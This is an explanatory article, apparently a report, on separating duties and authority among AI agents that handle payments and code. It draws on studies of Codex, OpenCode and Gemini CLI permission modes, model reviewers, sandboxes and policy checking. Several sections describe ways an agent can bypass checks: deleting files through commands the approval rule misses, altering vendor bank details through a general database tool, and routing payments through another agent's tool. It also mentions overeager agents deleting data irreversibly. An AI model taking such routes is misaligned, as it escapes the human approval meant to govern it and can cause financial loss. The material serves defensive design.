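When the tests ran one case at a time, the ledger recorded every decision and execution. But when two processes wrote to it at once, it lost 9.66% of the records. The loss rose to 21.93% with four writers and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this by making each process lock the file, write its record in a single operation and confirm that the record had reached the disk. The ledger then lost no records in five repetitions with up to eight writers, though each write took about 4.5 times as long.

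These losses can affect payments as well as audits. If the executor checks the ledger for used approvals, a lost record makes a used approval look new. The original software also silently skipped damaged lines when reading the ledger, so nobody would have known it was incomplete. A company that runs forty copies of an agent at month-end should test its ledger under that load.

Lookups also slow down as the ledger grows. Finding a recent approval among 50,000 lines took 164 milliseconds. Jing then made the software search backwards from the end, which cut the time to under one millisecond. Jing estimates that a few hundred decisions a day would produce 50,000 lines within a month or two.

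Jing's paper is a single-author preprint, and Jing built both the system and the benchmark and ran everything on one machine. It excludes agents that collude, so it does not show what would happen if the planner and an approving agent worked together. The reported defects are more credible than the overall success rates, because a system either runs a swapped file or doesn't, while the success rates depend heavily on which attacks Jing included.

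### How one approval can pay twice

A single-use approval can still lead to two payments. Suppose the treasury clerk confirms the $8,200 payment to Hargreaves, the gate issues a single-use token, and the executor pays. The connection drops before the bank's reply arrives. The agent has no record that the payment went through, so it submits the request again. Because the clerk has confirmed this payment, the gate issues a new token. That token is unused, so the executor pays again.

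Shah and Kathrotia warn that an action approved once can run several times when agents revise their plans, retry, delegate or restart after a crash. They cite *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often agents repeat a request. The study gave three families of models 282 high-risk actions and left the outcome uncertain in one of four ways. Across 10,152 runs, the agents made an equivalent request again at a rate of 39.8%.

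| What made the outcome uncertain | Rate of repeated requests |
|---|---|
| The confirmation never arrived | 58% |
| The call timed out | 46% |
| The result was ambiguous | 31% |
| The agent delegated the work or restarted | 24% |

Retrying is often sensible, since some of those payments really will have failed. The mistake is to keep track of tokens when the company needs to keep track of the clerk's decision. The remedy by Xu and colleagues, called CapLease, stores each confirmation with the action it covers and the number of times that action may run. For a single payment, it works like this:

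1. Issue: the system creates one record for the clerk's confirmation. If the agent asks again, it gets the same record.
2. Prepare: before contacting the bank, the executor marks the record as in progress and attaches a fixed key to the payment. If two copies of the executor try this at once, only one succeeds.
3. Commit: when the bank confirms the payment, the executor marks the record as complete.

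If the bank's reply goes missing, the executor sends the payment again with the same key. A bank that recognises the key returns the earlier result and doesn't pay twice. If the clerk authorised *b* payments, then

payments made ≤ executions admitted ≤ authorisations issued ≤ *b*.

The first inequality depends on the bank. Without its cooperation, the company can limit how many executions it starts but cannot guarantee how many payments result.

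In the experiment, a system that tracked only tokens issued a new one for every repeated request. CapLease stopped all the repeats, and so did an ordinary server that kept the same records. Companies therefore need a lasting record of the decision, but they do not need a special kind of token. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, which checks only the current call, and it let every repeat through. They then stopped and restarted the software at awkward moments in 12,000 trials, and no duplicate payments occurred as long as the receiving service recognised the key.

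The system also has to recognise when two differently worded requests are for the same payment. With rules written for each tool, 0.9% of equivalent requests still passed as new ones, compared with 13.9% without them. In accounts payable, the invoice number helps, but if the company pays an invoice in two instalments, the authorisation must cover both payments. The protection fails if someone mislabels a tool. When Xu and colleagues marked tools that change things as read-only, 97% of the cases in their security test became unsafe.

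*PACE* (2026) suggests a more cautious procedure for any bank that does not recognise such keys. The software writes to disk that it is about to send a request. After a crash, it retries automatically only if it can prove that the request was never sent. If there is a record of sending but no reply, someone should check the bank statement before anyone pays again. This procedure would fail if the ledger dropped records under load, because a missing record would look like proof that nothing was sent.

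Delegation can exceed a limit even if nothing fails. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), an agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two others, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the company ends up with two items. The paper's solution is for the first delegate to reserve the purchase, which leaves nothing for the second to buy. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) raises a similar concern about AP2, a protocol for agent payments, because retries and parallel calls undermine the assumption that an agent uses each authorisation exactly once.

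The counts also have to persist when the agent's history changes. Software that runs agents for long periods shortens old conversation to save space, and may return to an earlier point after an error. Either can erase the record of a payment, so Shah and Kathrotia keep approvals and execution counts outside the prompt.

### A trading system that separates overrides

Asking a second person to approve every action is slow. An alternative is to check actions automatically and ask a person only about those that fail. Yu, Rabhi and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software*, built an agent that works this way for an investment fund. It answers questions about the carbon emissions of the fund's holdings and submits trades. The fund's mandate limits the portfolio's carbon intensity, its exposure to high-emission companies and the size of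 any single holding.

The language model can request a trade, but a separate service decides whether the trade may proceed. This service stores the mandate, which a request cannot change, and checks each trade when it is submitted. The holdings and emission figures for the check come from other parts of the system, never from the model, so a figure the model made up cannot help a trade pass.

A trade within the mandate clears without a second person. If a trade breaches a limit and the portfolio manager asks for an override, the service holds the trade until someone with the override entitlement, such as a compliance officer, approves it. The approver must not be the person who submitted the trade. This condition matters if the fund ever gives one employee both roles, because she could then approve a colleague's override but not her own, as under an object-based conflict rule.

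Yu and colleagues ran a compliant trade and a breaching trade three times each. Every time, the system cleared the compliant trade and held the breaching one for approval. They had not connected the system to a market, so a cleared trade produced only a record. Their test shows that the gate follows its rule in a few simple cases, but it did not cover attacks or heavy use.

The arrangement also gives some control to whoever sets the mandate. Anyone who can raise a limit can let a trade through without an override, so the fund should not give that power to portfolio managers or their agents. Similarly, if an accounts-payable office automatically lets through payments below $500, anyone who can raise that threshold can let larger payments through too.

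### Approving a batch before the details are final

All the designs so far assume that the approver knows exactly what should happen. Sometimes she has to approve several alternatives in advance, and then checking the exact content of each payment is not enough. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much an attacker who controls the agent could misdirect in such a case.

In the paper's example, a company has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. Before leaving for the day, the payer approves the original recipients, one alternative recipient for each payment, and a rule that at most one payment may switch to its alternative. Later, someone decides that the 12-unit payment should switch, but the payments are due before the settlement service that carries them out can verify that decision. Every payment the attacker submits has an approved amount and recipient,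 so the service has to check the payments together to enforce the limit of one switch.

| Limit on payments to alternative recipients | Worst combination of wrong payments | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 units in total | 12 to the original recipient, and 4 to each of three alternatives | 24 |
| One payment | 12 to the original recipient, and 4 to one alternative | 16 |

The limit must be at least 12 units, because a lower limit would block the switch of the largest payment, which the payer approved. But a limit of 12 units also allows three payments of 4 units. Limiting the number of payments as well prevents this.

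No rule can guarantee a loss below 16 units unless the service has information about which plan is current. Switching only the second payment is also an approved plan, so the service has to accept it. The attacker can submit that plan in full, and nothing available to the service distinguishes it from a legitimate instruction. More generally, if up to *q* payments may switch and each alternative has the same amount as its original, the largest possible loss under the counting rule is the sum of the 2*q* largest payments. This happens when *q* payments that should have switched don't, and *q* others switch when they shouldn't.

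The settlement service counts each use of an alternative in the same operation as the payment, so a failed payment does not count as a use. Reissuing a credential must not reset the count, because a new token must not renew the clerk's approval.

The saving depends on the batch. Zheng and colleagues compared the two limits on simulated transaction amounts, in batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could switch. Counting payments reduced the worst-case loss by 16% to 17%, but by only 2.69% on another set of test payments kept in their original sequences. It saves nothing if all the amounts are equal or if at least half the payments may switch. They invented the alternative recipients and moved no real money, so it is unclear how often companies face this situation. They note that AP2 already restricts overlapping authorisations, which may prevent the problem for companies that use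 it.

If the service can verify the final decision before it pays, the worst-case loss in this model falls to zero. Most suppliers' bills can wait until Monday, so an accounts-payable office should hold payments whose recipient is still in doubt and use a counting limit only for those it cannot delay.

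## What can an agent actually bring about with its permissions?

A gate and a separate executor protect payments only if the agent has no other way to move money or change where it goes. For example, an administrator might remove the `change_vendor` tool from the accounts-payable agent but leave it with a general database tool for answering questions about late bills. If that tool can write to the vendor file, the agent can still change a supplier's bank account number, even though the settings page correctly shows `change_vendor` as blocked.

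Permission settings describe an agent's tools, not the results the company cares about. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) proposes listing the results that matter and working out who could bring each one about by any available route.

### Outcomes and minimal sufficient coalitions

An outcome is a result that someone can verify, such as compensation reaching a client's bank account. Requesting and approving that payment are only steps towards the outcome. A group of principals is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome using only what the system lets them do. A sufficient group stays sufficient when more principals join, because the new members need not act. Chen and colleagues therefore record only minimal sufficient coalitions, which would stop being sufficient if any member left.

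They give the example of three banking systems in which a case handler wants to compensate a client:

| System | What the principals may do | Minimal sufficient coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| A | The case handler has no access to payments | None |
| B | The case handler can pay directly | {case handler} |
| C | The case handler can request a payment, and a payment reviewer can approve it | {case handler, payment reviewer} |

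System B makes the payment possible, and system C keeps it possible but requires a second person.

One outcome can have several minimal coalitions of different sizes. If an administrator could also pay alone in system C, the bank would have two coalitions, and the smaller one would determine how well it is protected. The same reasoning applies to changes over time. Suppose a company's gate lets the agent release payments alone whenever the treasury clerk is on leave. Chen and colleagues would say that a payment needs only one principal under those settings. Two take part on most days, but an attacker can wait until the clerk is on leave.

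Li, Tripunitara and Bizri's counting rule specifies how many principals a task should need, while Chen and colleagues determine how many it actually needs in a working system. A separate preprint, *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), also defines minimal sufficient coalitions but counts trust domains, so two principals controlled by the same party count as one.

### Three measures of authority

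Chen and colleagues call their list of outcomes a portfolio. Suppose it contains *n* outcomes, and a system with particular settings can bring about *r* of them. For each outcome *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the size of its smallest coalition, and let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes principal *p*. The three measures are:

- System Authority, the share of outcomes the system can bring about: *v* = *r* / *n*
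- Authority Separation, the average number of principals each of those outcomes requires: *m̄* = Σ *m*(*x*) / *r*, summed over the *r* reachable outcomes
- Principal Authority, what one principal can do alone or as a necessary partner: *a*(*p*) = (1/*n*) Σ 1/*d*(*p*, *x*), summed over all *n* outcomes

A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can bring about alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and 0 if it belongs to none of the minimal coalitions for that outcome.

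Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a mode called "Ask for approval". In a portfolio of 599 outcomes, the agent can bring about 318 alone and 279 with the user's approval, while two are out of reach. This gives:

- *v* = 597/599 = 0.997
- *m̄* = (318 × 1 + 279 × 2)/597 = 1.467
- *a*(agent) = (318 + 279/2)/599 = 0.764
- *a*(user) = (279/2)/599 = 0.233

An agent that can bring about an outcome alone has a Principal Authority of 1 for it, even if a second agent could also do so alone. Older measures of voting power instead divide a fixed total among the agents. Suppose A can bring about an outcome alone, and B and C can do so only together. The Shapley value, a standard measure from game theory, gives A 2/3 and B and C 1/6 each, whereas Chen and colleagues give A 1 and B and C 1/2 each. Their measure suits security better, because A is no less dangerous when B and C can also bring about the outcome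 together.

### Thirteen configurations of three coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to Codex, OpenCode (an open-source coding agent) and Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent). The 599 outcomes range from reading a protected file to deleting a database, deploying software and giving someone access to a document. Each has a strict test of completion. Replacing a credential, for example, counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

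They studied the source code of one fixed version of each product and ran operations in simulated environments, supplying the approval decisions themselves. For each reachable outcome, they kept evidence that a particular group could bring it about and an argument that no smaller group could. For each unreachable outcome, they recorded what blocked the routes. Thirteen configurations, meaning combinations of settings, gave these results:

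| Configuration | One principal is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Out of reach | Average needed (*m̄*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Ask or Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 |
| Gemini, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 |
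| Gemini, Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 |
| Gemini, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 |
| Gemini, Plan with model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 |

In Codex, the second principal is the user in Ask mode and a reviewing model called Guardian in Auto mode. OpenAI defines full access as running with no sandbox boundary and no approval prompts. Full access adds only two outcomes to what the agent can bring about, because the user or Guardian could already approve almost everything else. The more important change is that 279 outcomes no longer need their approval.

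In OpenCode's Plan mode, the main agent cannot use the ordinary editing tool on most files, but it can run shell commands that edit files, and it can delegate to other agents. Plan and Build modes can therefore bring about the same 537 outcomes, each of which needs only one agent. OpenCode asks the user to approve some requests, but for each of these outcomes, some agent can reach it without approval.

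Gemini's Plan mode has no shell tool, and the number of reachable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. In all three products, the shell gives access to databases, networks and build systems, so the number of tools an agent has is a poor measure of what it can do. Gemini's model review leaves the reachable outcomes unchanged but requires a reviewing model for all but 11, which finish before the review stage. This raises the average number of required principals by nearly one in every mode.

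The averages can mislead on their own. Gemini's Plan mode is more restricted than Default, but its lower *m̄* (1.092 against 1.857) makes it look worse. The average is lower because Plan mode makes most of the outcomes that needed the user impossible.

Giving every outcome equal weight also hides differences in harm. Reading a page of a manual counts as much as deleting a database, so two systems with the same score could pose very different risks. Chen and colleagues describe equal weighting as a convention for comparison, and an organisation can choose other weights.

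The results apply only to the versions examined, which were obtained in August 2026, and these products change quickly. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, described Codex's controls as two mechanisms in its April edition and four layers in its July edition. According to the documentation for OpenCode's second version, a request that matches no rule waits for a decision. That could change the counts for Plan mode if no other rule allows shell commands.

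### When an added agent copies authority

Suppose the accounts-payable office adds a second agent to make payments safer. If the new agent has the same tools and can pay without the first, either agent can now pay alone, which Chen and colleagues call authority replication. If the first agent can only request payments and the second can only approve them, the office has separated authority, because every payment needs both agents.

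| Design | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Score for this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One agent pays | {first} | First 1 |
| Either agent can pay | {first}, {second} | First 1, second 1 |
| Both must take part | {first, second} | First 1/2, second 1/2 |

A forged email has to fool only one agent in the second design but both in the third. Agents built on the same model would probably make the same mistakes, so the benefit of the third design depends on how independent its agents are.

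Coding agents often create helpers with the same authority as their own. Each assistant that Codex creates inherits the main agent's permissions and approval settings, so it also scores 0.764 in Ask mode. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking through code, but it can bring about all 537 reachable outcomes alone, as many as the main agent. Gemini's helpers differ in their authority. The Generalist agent matches the main one wherever Gemini has a shell, the Investigator can only read (0.115 without model review), and the CLI Help agent can bring about nothing in the portfolio.

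Delegation does not count as a second signature. If one agent tells another to delete a file and the second agent deletes it alone, Chen and colleagues count one principal. They treat the first agent's instruction as preparation, unless the system also requires that agent to take part in the deletion.

Gemini's model review separates authority between the main agent and a reviewer. In Yolo mode, which rarely asks the user, turning the review on lowers the main agent's score from 0.916 to 0.468, because the agent then needs the reviewer for almost everything. The reviewer scores 0.450.

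A reviewer can also hold authority of its own. Codex's Guardian and the user in Ask mode review the same 279 outcomes, but Guardian can also bring about 134 outcomes alone, and it scores 0.457 compared with the user's 0.233. Its "read-only" profile restricts only file writes, and 27 of the 134 outcomes change something else, such as terminal settings or an open database transaction. In accounts payable, a component that approves payments should therefore have no route to the bank, whatever its label.

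A required reviewer adds one to the count even if it approves everything. Codex's Ask and Auto modes therefore have the same totals, although a person reviews in Ask mode and a model reviews in Auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts were probably safe, but users' attention also seems to decline over a session. When Anthropic planted dangerous commands in an experiment, testers stopped about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

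Model reviewers also approve most requests. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that Codex's reviewer approved about 99% of requests inside OpenAI. In their synthetic tests, it refused 90.3% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, such as deleting data irreversibly. They warn that the reviewer can be misled and does not guarantee security. Authority Separation records only that somebody has to approve an action, so neither the reviewer's success rate nor a tired user's affects it.

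### Checking requests and limiting what a process can reach

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two kinds of control in Codex. The sandbox sets what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for approval. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish request mediation, which allows or blocks individual requests, from a resource boundary, which limits what a running program can reach.

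The table covers eight outcomes in which files are deleted without a request for confirmation. Five of the targets are inside the agent's workspace, the folder it has permission to change, and three are outside. The table compares who has to take part if the agent sends the obvious deletion command with who has to take part once every route found is counted.

| Target and route | Codex, Ask | Codex, Full Access | OpenCode |
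|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the workspace, obvious command | Agent and user | Refused | Agent |
| Inside the workspace, any route | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Outside the workspace, obvious command | Agent and user | Refused | Agent and user |
| Outside the workspace, any route | Agent and user | Agent | Agent |

Codex's rule recognises the obvious delete command but misses some requests with the same effect. In Ask mode, an agent can therefore delete files inside the workspace without the user's approval. It still needs approval to delete files outside the workspace, because the sandbox restricts the running program however the request was worded. Full Access has no sandbox, so an agent can delete all eight targets even though Codex refuses the obvious command. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell either, so when its check fails, an agent can act without the user's approval. Chen and colleagues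 reported these gaps privately to OpenAI and OpenCode on 25 September 2026, but they caution that this does not mean the products' maintainers have confirmed them.

Request checks also cover only some of an agent's actions. In one illustrative set of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. If the sandbox contained something valuable, the agent could reach it without review.

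In accounts payable, a gate that detects calls to `release_payment` is a request check, while a network rule that lets only the executor connect to the bank is a resource boundary. The gate is still useful because the network rule cannot distinguish a correct invoice from a false one.

An approval prompt during normal work is weak evidence that the outcome itself requires approval. In eight cases, Codex needed a reviewer's approval for the usual way of doing something, but Chen and colleagues found another way that didn't need it. For example, the usual procedure for installing a software package needed approval because it touched files outside the workspace that the installation did not require.

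Chen and colleagues may have missed other routes to an outcome. Including a missed route can only let more groups of principals bring it about, so a system may be able to do more, and an outcome may need fewer principals, than they report. Both errors make a system look safer than it is. Principal Authority can be too high or too low, because a new route may give one principal more power while making another unnecessary.

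### Measuring a payment process

An organisation cannot take its answer from these 599 outcomes. Only two concern business commitments, namely placing and cancelling an order, and neither releases a payment. To measure its own process, it would need to:

1. List outcomes as results it can verify, such as "the money for an approved invoice reaches an account other than the supplier's".
2. Fix the starting conditions, including software versions, stored credentials and any approvals already given.
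3. List the principals, including service accounts, any agents that other agents may create, and whoever can change the gate's rules.
4. Trace every route to each outcome through tools, direct database access, the bank's portal, forgotten tokens and delegation.
5. Try those routes on a copy of the systems with invented suppliers, with approval given and with approval withheld, and then try again without each participant in turn.
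6. Keep evidence of each success and a reason why every other known route fails, and repeat the work when the software or settings change.

The count depends on the starting conditions. The manager counts as a participant in paying an invoice if the outcome starts with the invoice unapproved and ends with payment, but not if she approved it beforehand. The gate and the executor are not principals in this method because they are fixed programs and make no decisions, but someone who can rewrite them may belong in a coalition.

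Suppose the agent can enter invoices and submit payment requests, and the treasury clerk must approve each request. The table shows the minimal coalitions for five outcomes, before and after an administrator gives the agent a database tool that can write to the vendor file. For the two payment outcomes, an invoice has already been approved.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier | {agent, treasury clerk} | The same |
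| Change a supplier's account number | {vendor clerk} | {vendor clerk}, {agent} |
| Make a false bill ready to pay | {agent, department manager} | The same |
| Send the supplier's payment to another account | {vendor clerk, agent, treasury clerk} | {agent, treasury clerk} |
| Mark the bank statement as reconciled | {accountant} | The same |

System Authority is 1 in both cases because someone could already bring about every outcome. Authority Separation falls from 1.8 to 1.6. The agent's Principal Authority rises from 0.27 to 0.50. The vendor clerk's falls from 0.27 to 0.20, even though the clerk has lost no access, because diverting a payment no longer requires the clerk and therefore adds nothing to the clerk's score.

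The history-based conflict rule should stop the agent from requesting a payment after it has changed the account number. But if the database tool bypasses the ordinary vendor program, the gate's log may not show who made the change. The treasury clerk then sees a payment request whose account number matches the vendor record, and approves it.

A coalition can be sufficient even if none of its members knows what the group is bringing about. One forged email could cause the agent to change the number and submit the request, and the clerk could then complete the theft by doing her job as usual. A thief may therefore not need three willing accomplices, even when the theft requires three principals.

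The office should set a minimum for each serious outcome instead of relying on the average. It might require three principals to send a payment to a new account, and treat a drop to two as a reason to withdraw the new tool. The office can work through five outcomes by hand, but a company with thousands of entitlements would need software to find the coalitions.

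## Can an entitlement map be checked by computation?

Software can check an entitlement map by treating it as a graph and tracing every route from each principal to the permissions it can reach. This is quick for most rules, even with thousands of entitlements. However, the result is only as accurate as the map, and the check will miss any credential that nobody recorded.

### From grants to violations

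The check has five steps:

1. Collect the grants from every system. These include role and group memberships, stored tokens, the tools each agent can call, and which agents can delegate to which others.
2. Draw the graph. Each principal, role, credential, tool and permission becomes a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can use the second.
3. Compute effective permissions. Start from one principal and follow every arrow until nothing new turns up. If an arrow needs someone else's approval, stop there, unless the search has also reached the approver's credential. Repeat this for each principal.
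4. Test the conflict rules. For a pair rule, look for both permissions in one principal's set. For a rule that a task must need at least *k* principals, combine the sets of every group of *k* − 1.
5. Report the route behind each violation, arrow by arrow.

Suppose the accounts-payable office has three agents. It keeps its four pair rules (V–P, I–A, A–P and P–R) and also wants V, I, A and P to need at least three principals. The map starts like this:

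```
agent 1  ->  role "supplier intake"   ->  V, I
agent 2  ->  role "invoice approval"  ->  A
agent 3  ->  tool pay_supplier  ->  bank credential  ->  P
```

No agent holds a forbidden pair, and no two agents together hold all four permissions, so the map passes.

An administrator then lets agent 1 call `pay_supplier` freely, to save a hand-off. This adds one arrow, from agent 1 to the tool. Agent 1's role does not change, but it can now reach P through the tool and the bank credential. It now effectively holds V, I and P, which breaks V–P, and it needs only agent 2 to complete the set.

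Suppose that instead of making that change, the administrator set up agents 2 and 3 to share one service account. The account needs both A and P, so each agent can use both. This breaks the A–P rule. It also breaks the rule about three principals, because agent 1 needs only one of the others to complete the set.

| Map | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Pair rule broken | Principals needed for V, I, A and P |
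|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | V, I | A | P | None | 3 |
| Agent 1 can call agent 3's payment tool | V, I, P | A | P | V–P | 2 |
| Agents 2 and 3 share a service account | V, I | A, P | A, P | A–P | 2 |

The route `agent 1 -> pay_supplier -> bank credential -> P` shows an administrator which arrow to remove. If she learns only that agent 1 holds P, she will look at the agent's role and find nothing wrong.

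She could also keep the arrow but require the treasury clerk's approval before the tool pays. The search would then stop at the tool, and agent 1 would no longer count as holding P. But if agent 1 could read the mailbox that receives the clerk's one-time codes, the search would continue past the approval.

### Pairs are cheap to check, but groups can be expensive

Rules that forbid one principal from holding a pair of roles are easy to check because each principal can be checked separately. Li and colleagues prove that the time needed to check rules against combining roles grows, at worst, with the number of users multiplied by the number of roles and the number of rules. If an administrator gives one user a new role, the software needs to recheck only that user's roles.

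Checking that a task requires a minimum number of principals means testing groups of principals. A company with 1,000 principals has 499,500 pairs to test if the minimum is three, and about 8.25 trillion groups of five if it is six.

A cleverer method can skip many of those groups, but probably not enough in the worst case. The question is a form of set covering, the standard hard problem of deciding whether a given number of sets can cover a list of items. Li and colleagues use this connection to prove that checking the rule is coNP-complete. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can avoid this. Anyone can confirm a violation by adding up the group's permissions, but it is hard to establish that no such group exists.

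This hardly matters for accounts payable. Li and colleagues point out that the simple method slows down exponentially only as *k* grows, which is usually small. The number of permissions is small too. An agent can hold V, I, A and P in 15 non-empty combinations, so software can sort any number of agents into 15 groups and test at most 105 pairs of groups.

It is harder to tell whether the rules will still guarantee the minimum after people and agents change roles. Suppose the office forbids anyone to hold both the "vendor maintenance" and "payments" roles. The treasury clerk who helped tidy the vendor file obeyed this rule, because her V came from the "year-end clean-up" group. When a permission can come from several roles, software has to search for an allowed combination of roles that supplies everything the task needs. Li and colleagues prove that this problem is also coNP-complete, even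 when the rules only exclude pairs of roles and only need to stop one person from holding every permission. They also show how to translate it into satisfiability (SAT), a logic problem that existing solvers often handle well in practice.

All of these proofs assume that holding one permission never implies holding another. Agent 1's new arrow violates this assumption because permission to call the tool also gives it P. The office should therefore test its rules against effective permissions, found by following every route, rather than against the original list of grants.

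### Can anyone still finish the work?

Rules can also be so strict that they stop legitimate work. Suppose agent X may enter and approve invoices, agent Y may only enter them, and nobody may approve an invoice they entered. X can approve the invoices Y enters, but nobody can approve the ones X enters.

The general question is whether every step can go to an authorised user without breaking a rule. Wang and Li call this the workflow satisfiability problem in *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems* and prove that it is NP-complete, which means a valid plan is easy to check but can be very hard to find. The problem stays hard even if every rule only requires two steps to have different users.

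The proof of that last result uses graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours and the number of colours is limited. Steps correspond to points and users to colours. For the five accounts-payable permissions, with the links V–P, I–A, A–P and P–R, two colours are enough, one for P and I and the other for V, A and R. A small company's owner and one agent could therefore divide all five permissions without breaking a pair rule. Adding V–A joins V, A and P in a triangle, which needs three colours and therefore three principals.

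The hard cases in this proof have many more steps than users, which Wang and Li say is rare in practice. A real workflow may have five steps and dozens of possible users. Trying every assignment of *n* users to *k* steps means testing *n*^*k* plans, according to *Valued Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015). For 40 agents and five steps, that is about 102 million plans. *Tight Lower Bounds for the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* (2015) describes algorithms whose fastest-growing factor is about *k*^*k*. This factor is 3,125 for five steps, regardless of the number of agents, but it reaches ten billion for ten steps.

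These faster algorithms need rules that treat all users alike, such as "the same user" or "different users". Wang and Li show that the algorithms probably cannot be extended to arbitrary relations between users, such as "not a close relative of the person who prepared the proposal". But Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) prove in *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem* that the problem stays manageable if the relations sort users into groups, such as departments. A rule that two agents must run on different models has the same form if each agent runs on only one model.

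General-purpose solvers may be enough for most companies. Karapetyan and Gutin (2021) report in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers* that, with a suitable formulation, such solvers perform much like the specialised algorithms and can handle most practical cases.

An office can run the check once, when it designs the workflow, or each time a user takes a step. Crampton and colleagues describe the second use. The software treats each finished step as assigned only to the user who performed it, then checks whether anyone can complete the rest. In the example, it would stop X from entering invoice 4471 and leave the entry to Y.

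The office may also want to know whether the work can continue if some agents are unavailable, for example after it suspends them over an incident. With the original map, losing any one of the three agents stops payments. Wang and Li prove that the general question is PSPACE-complete when users can drop out partway through, so it is probably harder still.

### Comparing two versions of a policy

Administrators edit policies constantly, and it is easy to widen access by accident. A solver can look for a request that the new policy allows and the old one refuses. If *old*(*x*) and *new*(*x*) are true for the requests each policy allows, the solver searches for an *x* that makes

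*new*(*x*) and not *old*(*x*)

true. If there is none, the new policy grants nothing extra. If there is one, the solver can return it as an example.

Suppose a rule for Friday's payments allows up to $25,000 against invoices 4471, 4475 and 4480. A proposed version drops invoice 4480 but raises the limit to $30,000. Because it lists fewer invoices, a reviewer might mistake it for a restriction. The solver could return a payment of $26,000 against invoice 4471, which only the proposed version allows. Progent's check for widened rules works this way.

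Amazon's tool Zelkova does the same for access policies in Amazon's cloud. It translates the policies into logical formulas and passes these to a solver. The solver covers every request that the formulas can describe, whereas testing would cover only the sample requests tried. Amazon uses Zelkova, for example, to warn customers whose stored files are open to the public.

Not every policy language suits this treatment, since a policy written as an ordinary program could be impossible to analyse fully. Amazon designed Cedar, which it released as open source in 2023, to leave out features such as loops so that solvers can compare policies. Cedar refuses any request that no policy permits, and a "forbid" policy overrides every "permit". A policy for agent 3 might read:

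```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"agent-3",
  action == Action::"release_payment",
  resource
) when { resource.amount <= 25000 };
```

Amazon now offers Cedar for agents as well. In its Bedrock AgentCore service, a gateway outside the agent can check each tool call against Cedar policies before the tool runs.

This kind of comparison considers one request at a time, so it can miss the violation in the three-agent example. Agent 1 has no policy that permits `release_payment`, and a solver will confirm that Cedar refuses any such request from it. But if agent 3's payment tool accepts calls from agent 1 and pays under agent 3's name, the request reaches the gateway as agent 3's, and Cedar allows it. The solver's answer about the policy is correct, but the map is missing an arrow between the two agents, where the policy does not apply.

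### What could the map become?

So far, the check has covered what principals can do with their current permissions. Agents can also create other agents, issue tokens and pass on permissions, so a map that passes the check may fail it hours later without any change by an administrator. Ideally, the office would know whether any sequence of permitted changes could give agent 1 the permission P.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, proved that no algorithm can decide for every system whether it is safe for a given right. Their model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or process) and a column for each object (such as a file), and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands can add or delete rights, and create or destroy subjects and objects, if certain other rights are present. A system is safe for a right if no sequence of commands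 can put that right in a cell that lacked it.

The proof shows that such a table can simulate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, the symbol in it becomes a right, and ownership links each cell to the next. Every move of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject. One particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will do that, so none can determine whether an arbitrary system is safe.

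Harrison and colleagues stress that the theorem does not rule out proving a particular system safe, or finding an algorithm for a restricted class of systems. They found one for systems in which each command performs a single operation, but described these as too limited to be realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. If commands cannot create anything, an algorithm can always decide whether a system is safe, but the problem is PSPACE-complete and so probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

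Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the paper, neither of them in the undecidability proof. One is in the proof of how hard the single-operation case is, and they give a corrected version. The other concerns the translation of one version of the safety question into another.

In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a more practical restricted system, whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size, according to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) find that, under mild assumptions, the safety problem is coNP-complete for next-generation access control, a newer model that grants access according to attributes of users and resources. Their algorithm is much faster than trying every possibility, but it runs close to its worst case on real examples of mutually exclusive attributes. Such attributes are a kind of conflict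 rule, so the rules that keep duties separate may also make it harder to predict how the map could change.

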